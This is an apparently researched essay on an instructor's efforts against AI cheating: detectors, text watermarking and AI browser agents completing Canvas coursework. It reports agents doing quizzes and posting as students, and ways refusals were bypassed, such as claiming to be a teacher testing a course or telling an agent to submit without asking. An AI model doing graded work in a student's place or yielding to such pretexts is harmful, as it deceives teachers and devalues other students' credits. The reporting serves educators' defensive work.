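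Mills was surprised that no student opposed detection in her anonymous survey at the end of that semester. Most were content or had mixed feelings, though she acknowledges that some may not have trusted the anonymity. But in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, Reagle describes receiving the lowest student evaluations since at least 2019 after using Pangram, a newer detector that Mills had asked her college to consider. Reagle blamed the evaluations partly on resentment of detection and enforcement, and planned to replace some writing with quizzes. Mills's lenient use of detection results may explain some of the difference.

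Newer detectors may well be more accurate, though Epoch AI's tests suggest that they do much worse when AI text imitates a particular author. A correct overall score can also mislead. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, describes a report that Pangram accurately rated as 9% AI-generated while misidentifying which parts the AI had written. A teacher relying on such a result could confront a student about a paragraph the student had actually written.

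Some teachers have given up on take-home essays instead. In *How to Save the Take-Home Essay by Making the Writing Process Visible*, Gortmaker (2026) warns that moving to in-class writing seriously harms the more advanced writing taught in college, and prefers software that shows how a student wrote an essay. Mills had made a similar point about class time in 2023, but she expected to use a fair amount of in-class writing when she returned to teaching in person in 2026. She hoped it would also help her better judge Turnitin's flags.

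In July 2026 she was still combining all these methods. She was confident that most of her students had done their own work that semester, but she remained unsure about a couple and had given them the benefit of the doubt.

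## What Mills asked of OpenAI and other AI companies

Near the end of her *Chronicle* essay, Mills wrote that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 for half a year while it tried to reduce the possible harms, but "came nowhere near eliminating them". She found the company's own list of dangers, which included weapons proliferation, personalised phishing and a flood of disinformation, "sobering, if not outright terrifying". She also quoted OpenAI's admission that its safeguards were limited and sometimes brittle.

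Mills reported that critics thought OpenAI should not have released GPT-4 and wanted the company to take responsibility for the results, but she did not say herself that it should have withheld the model. She was more interested in the fact that OpenAI and its critics both seemed to want guardrails. She thought academics should help design these guardrails and not let the technology intimidate them. She suggested the college classroom as a good place to debate the guardrails.

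Mills named no particular guardrail for OpenAI in the essay, although she had asked the company for watermarking during the testing. Two other GPT-4 testers made more definite proposals. Aviv Ovadya wanted more robust testing, and Heather Frase wanted a public record of incidents. Neither proposal would have done much about the problem Mills was studying. She had already found that GPT-4 could write a passable student essay, and people who believe a student wrote an essay would not report it as an incident.

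### Marking AI text

In *Towards Transparency*, her slides for a University of Southern California symposium on May 1, 2023, Mills (2023) made a fuller case for marking AI text. Her concerns went well beyond student essays. She wanted people to be able to screen out spam and disinformation, check AI text for errors and bias, and know when they were dealing with another person. She accepted that some kinds of writing don't need a label, but wondered whether people might have a right to know the origin of others.

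A watermark is possible because a language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word. In one common design, software uses the previous word and a secret key to select half of the vocabulary, then makes the model more likely to choose words from that half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. In a human text of 200 words, about 100 would be favoured by chance, and fewer than one such text in 300 would reach 120. If an essay of that length has 140, a machine almost certainly wrote it. An ordinary AI detector has no such signal and can only make an estimate from the style.

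Paraphrasing weakens the watermark. Whether a word counts as favoured depends on the word before it, so changing one word can undo two matches. If a student puts the essay through a paraphrasing program and only a quarter of the original word pairs survive, the expected count of favoured words drops from 140 to about 110, which roughly one human text in 11 would reach by chance.

In the slides, Mills also describes a proposal from researchers at UMass Amherst and Google that works better on paraphrased text. An AI company would store everything its model generated, and people could submit a suspicious text for comparison. A language model would look for stored passages with the same meaning. The drawback is privacy, since the company would have to keep everything its model wrote for its users.

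Mills suggested that regulation might require companies to keep such records. Governments could also offer prizes for better ways of identifying AI text, and ban software and marketing designed to help people pass it off as human. She quoted Sarah Elaine Eaton, who thinks that human and AI writing will blend so thoroughly that trying to separate them is "pointless and futile". Mills compared the problem to cybersecurity, which is never completely reliable but is still worth having.

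The comparison is reasonable, but watermarking works only if the company that makes the model cooperates, and better engineering can't change that. If OpenAI marked its text and a competitor didn't, students could switch to the competitor's model. A watermark also doesn't show whether a student's teacher had allowed AI.

OpenAI developed a text watermark. In August 2024 it said the method was highly accurate and withstood limited paraphrasing, but that people could defeat it by translating the text or having another model reword it. It also worried that a watermark might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. It was still considering the method while researching alternatives. The fact that people could evade the watermark is a weak reason to release nothing, since some students would paste in the essay without altering it. The worry about second-language writers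 is harder to answer, because their text would be marked even when their use of AI was legitimate.

### AI agents in Canvas

By 2025 Mills was also worried about AI agents, which can act on websites for a user. In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, she describes trying Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity. She used a free account on Canvas, a learning management system that colleges use to post and collect coursework. The account was not connected to her college or to any student's data. Comet "jumped right into completing quizzes". According to the University of Missouri System's *AI Agents*, she tried both Comet and OpenAI's Atlas browser on quizzes and discussions.

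Agents were a more serious problem for Mills than essays pasted from a chatbot. Her 2023 advice to teachers had relied on making assignments interesting enough that students would want to do them, but a student who tells an agent to finish everything due today may never see the assignments. Mills suspected that an agent could complete much of her own online course, even though it included personal topics, choices for students and work collected in stages.

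She didn't want colleges to respond by abandoning online courses, which made up 57% of California community college offerings in 2023. Many online students have jobs, families or disabilities that keep them from coming to campus. She accepted that some supervised in-person assessment might be necessary, but wanted the companies to do their part first.

In a post on October 18, 2025, Mills bluntly criticized OpenAI and Instructure, the company that owns Canvas. The two had announced a partnership to bring AI into Canvas and had advertised that it would be clear which work was the student's. Mills pointed out that both companies were letting ChatGPT's agent do students' work in Canvas.

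In her essay, published the next day, Mills wrote that AI companies could instruct their agents not to complete work in student accounts, or label the agents so that websites could block them. Learning management systems could also look for patterns of activity typical of agents. In an interview for the Online Learning Podcast (2025), she favoured the measures that AI companies could take themselves. An agent asked to complete an assignment could decline and offer to coach the student instead.

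Refusal makes more sense here than it did for essay requests to GPT-4, because an agent in Canvas works from a page that shows a quiz and a student's account. There is also some evidence that companies can make their agents refuse. Jason Johnston, one of the podcast's hosts, said that ChatGPT had refused such work when it ran on an earlier model, though it complied once he said he was a teacher testing the course. After GPT-5 came out, it proceeded without refusing first.

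Mills doesn't use her GPT-4 testing as an argument in this campaign. She doesn't mention it in the October essay, and on the podcast she mentions it only when introducing herself, saying she "did some testing" for OpenAI early on. But the campaign continues a concern she raised in 2022, when she asked OpenAI to make machine-written text identifiable. Three years later, she was asking AI companies to make machine activity identifiable too.

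### The Modern Language Association's statement

The executive council of the Modern Language Association (MLA) issued a statement on AI agents in October 2025. Mills was on the task force that drafted it. In an interview for the MLA Newsletter's *Educational Technologies and AI Agents* (2025), she says that members held widely different views of AI but could "speak with one voice" on this issue. In a May 2025 survey, 90% of respondents wanted the association to promote public awareness of the continuing value of human reading and writing.

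*AI is an Academic Freedom Issue*, from Academic Freedom on the Line, quotes the MLA's main demands. The MLA wants faculty involved at every level in choosing and buying educational technology, including AI. It also asks lawmakers, makers of learning management systems and companies with agent browsers to cooperate so that colleges can block agents when they need to. The MLA acknowledges that colleges may lack the technical capacity to do this alone.

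The MLA's proposal is more cautious than Mills's request. It would let each college decide whether to block agents, whereas an agent that refused coursework would do so everywhere. Matthew Kirschenbaum, an English professor on the task force, put more emphasis on faculty losing control of teaching to outside vendors. He advised members to join the campus committees that sign technology contracts, though he conceded that the work was not glamorous.

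The MLA also warned of a loop in which AI generates an assignment, an agent submits AI work for it, and AI-driven measures evaluate the result. Downes, a commentator on educational technology, found the loop interesting because he thought it would isolate the human work in each step, which would be the only thing distinguishing one run from another.

Teachers elsewhere were making similar demands. On October 31 the Foothill Academic Senate's *Urgent Feature Request to Prevent Agentic AI Systems from Accessing Canvas* (2025) asked a California community college district to press Instructure to make Canvas detect and block automated activity, stop outside agents from logging in to student accounts, and give administrators tools to spot patterns of AI use. This is the kind of pressure Mills had called for, though the letter doesn't mention her.

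### How the companies replied

Perplexity had advertised Comet to students by showing it doing their homework. When a video of the agent completing coursework appeared online, Perplexity's chief executive reposted it with the comment "Absolutely don't do this." In The Verge's *Tech companies don't care that students use their AI agents to cheat*, a company spokesperson replies that people have used every learning tool since the abacus to cheat, and that cheaters ultimately cheat only themselves. This doesn't answer Mills's complaint, because other online students also lose if employers stop trusting their credits, and an abacus can't take a course in a student's place.

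OpenAI's reply to The Verge was more conciliatory but contained no commitment about agents. Its vice president of education, Leah Belsky, said that everyone in education shared a responsibility to help students use AI well. That July, the company had added a study mode to ChatGPT that is meant to guide students without giving them answers. But students choose whether to turn it on, so it does little about those who want ChatGPT to do the work for them.

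Instructure gave two different reasons for not blocking agents. Yun Moh, a college instructional designer, had asked the company to block them and sent a video in which ChatGPT's agent introduced itself to classmates as him. Instructure marked the request "Will not consider". Nearly a month later, its executives wrote to Moh that they preferred to develop new ways of teaching with AI and wouldn't let fear of misuse stop them. A spokesperson later told The Verge that Instructure "will never be able to completely disallow AI agents", because it can't control software on a student's own device.

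Someone then filed a second request, *Block AI Agents from Logging in to Canvas*. Renee Carney, from Instructure's community team, was sympathetic. For important exams, she recommended proctoring and lockdown browsers, which restrict what else a student can open during a test. She also recommended authentic, higher-order assignments where AI is a less effective shortcut. This second suggestion is close to the out-prompting that Mills had called a dead end in 2023. Carney added that Instructure was talking with its AI partners about discouraging misuse. Mills had heard much the same from another Canvas representative, Melissa Lobel.

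### Whether blocking would work

Instructure is probably right that it can't stop agents by itself. Blackboard, which makes a competing learning management system, explains that agents click buttons and fill in forms through the student's own login, so their activity looks just like the student's. Moh's colleagues tried to catch agents by looking for students who submitted several assignments very quickly, but the agents could change their pace. Mills's own Canvas administrator told her that the college could do little except block agents on the campus wifi, which students don't have to use.

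Cooperation from AI companies would make the problem easier to manage, but wouldn't solve it. Mills showed that the existing safeguards were weak. Atlas occasionally refused, but she got around this by telling it to submit assignments without asking permission. A reader of her October essay argued that even if the big companies stopped their tools from doing coursework, somebody would build a cheating service on an open model. The reader also doubted that companies selling AI as essential preparation for work would want colleges to be able to block it.

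Mills had a precedent for public pressure, since Google had paused a "homework help" button in Chrome after teachers complained and a *Washington Post* columnist covered the issue. The precedent is modest because Google described the button as a test of a shortcut to its image search, which remained available.

Cognitive Resonance's *AI "agents," man* predicts a game of whac-a-mole, with a new offender appearing each time teachers defeat one. Harnish uses the same comparison but draws a different conclusion in *AI Agents, Browsers, and Assessment*, a guide he prepared with Google's Gemini that cites Mills's essay and a panel she joined in January 2026. He reports a consensus that students can get around blocks, but that blocks are still worth trying because they add friction. That position seems stronger, because a student who has to find an unfamiliar program and trust it with a college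 password is less likely to cheat on impulse than one whose ordinary browser will do the work on request.

The same reader also objected that if many online students already use AI to avoid the work, colleges may be taking their money, often borrowed, for degrees that leave them without useful skills. Better blocking wouldn't answer that objection. Mills wants to protect online courses because these students have few alternatives. But access to a course is worth much less if they learn nothing from it, so her case depends on how much of the cheating the companies could prevent.

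Blocking agents could also harm students who use assistive technology. A student who can't easily use a mouse might have an agent open pages and enter answers the student dictates. Canvas could wrongly flag such a student for cheating if it checked for unusual typing or mouse movements, since speech-control software can produce these too. Labelling agents would prevent this mistake, but a college that blocked all labelled agents would still stop the student from using one. Mills's proposal that agents refuse coursework would harm these students less, because an agent that refused could still help with navigation, but the agent's makers would have to distinguish between entering a student's answer and supplying one.

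### What had changed by late 2026

In early 2026 a new agent called Einstein attracted attention by offering to attend lectures, write papers and take tests in Canvas. Its co-creator, Advait Paliwal, compared students to horses, which cars had freed from pulling carriages. In 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?*, Mills says she understands his frustration with education but calls using such an agent academic fraud. She argues that it would ruin the credibility of online courses for students who work full time or are raising families. She again wants bots labelled, at least in some circumstances, and compares the work to cybersecurity.

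The AI companies had still not agreed to this by August 2026, when the *New York Times* reported on students handing entire online courses over to agents. *AI School Daze*, an article on the technology site Techstrong, summarises the report and says that people were beginning to question whether online degrees had any value. Tim Green (rawveg) gives more detail in *Six Words and a Login*, though his post is AI-assisted and second-hand. According to Green, the newspaper found that none of the companies stopped its agents from logging in to learning management systems. The companies had also declined educators' requests to make agents identify themselves.

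Green quotes Perplexity's explanation that identification "would put the student's privacy and security at risk". A label could reveal that a student with a disability relies on an agent, which is a real concern. But Canvas already identifies the account's owner, so the label would only need to add that software is operating the account. Agents also create privacy risks. The University of Missouri System warns that they may pick up restricted information in Canvas, such as the class roster.

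EdTech Magazine's *What Can Higher Ed IT Do About the Agentic AI Cheating Crisis?* concludes that no major learning management system can reliably distinguish a student from an agent acting in the student's place. Instructure had released its own agent, which the On EdTech article *Instructure Releases the IgniteAI Agent* describes as a chat-based assistant that works across Canvas, free to American customers until the end of June and a paid extra after that.

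The MLA task force also decided to take a position on AI that evaluates students' work. In MLA's *The Making of….Statement on AI and Assessment* (2026), its members explain that decision and report that teachers face growing encouragement, pressure and even mandates to use technology for feedback on writing.

Moodle, a competitor of Canvas, made the most direct attempt at what Mills wanted from learning management systems. In its webinar announcement, *AI Agents and Learning*, the company promises a live demonstration of software that detects AI agents on its platform. A demonstration can't show how many agents the software would miss in ordinary use, or how many real students it would mistake for agents.
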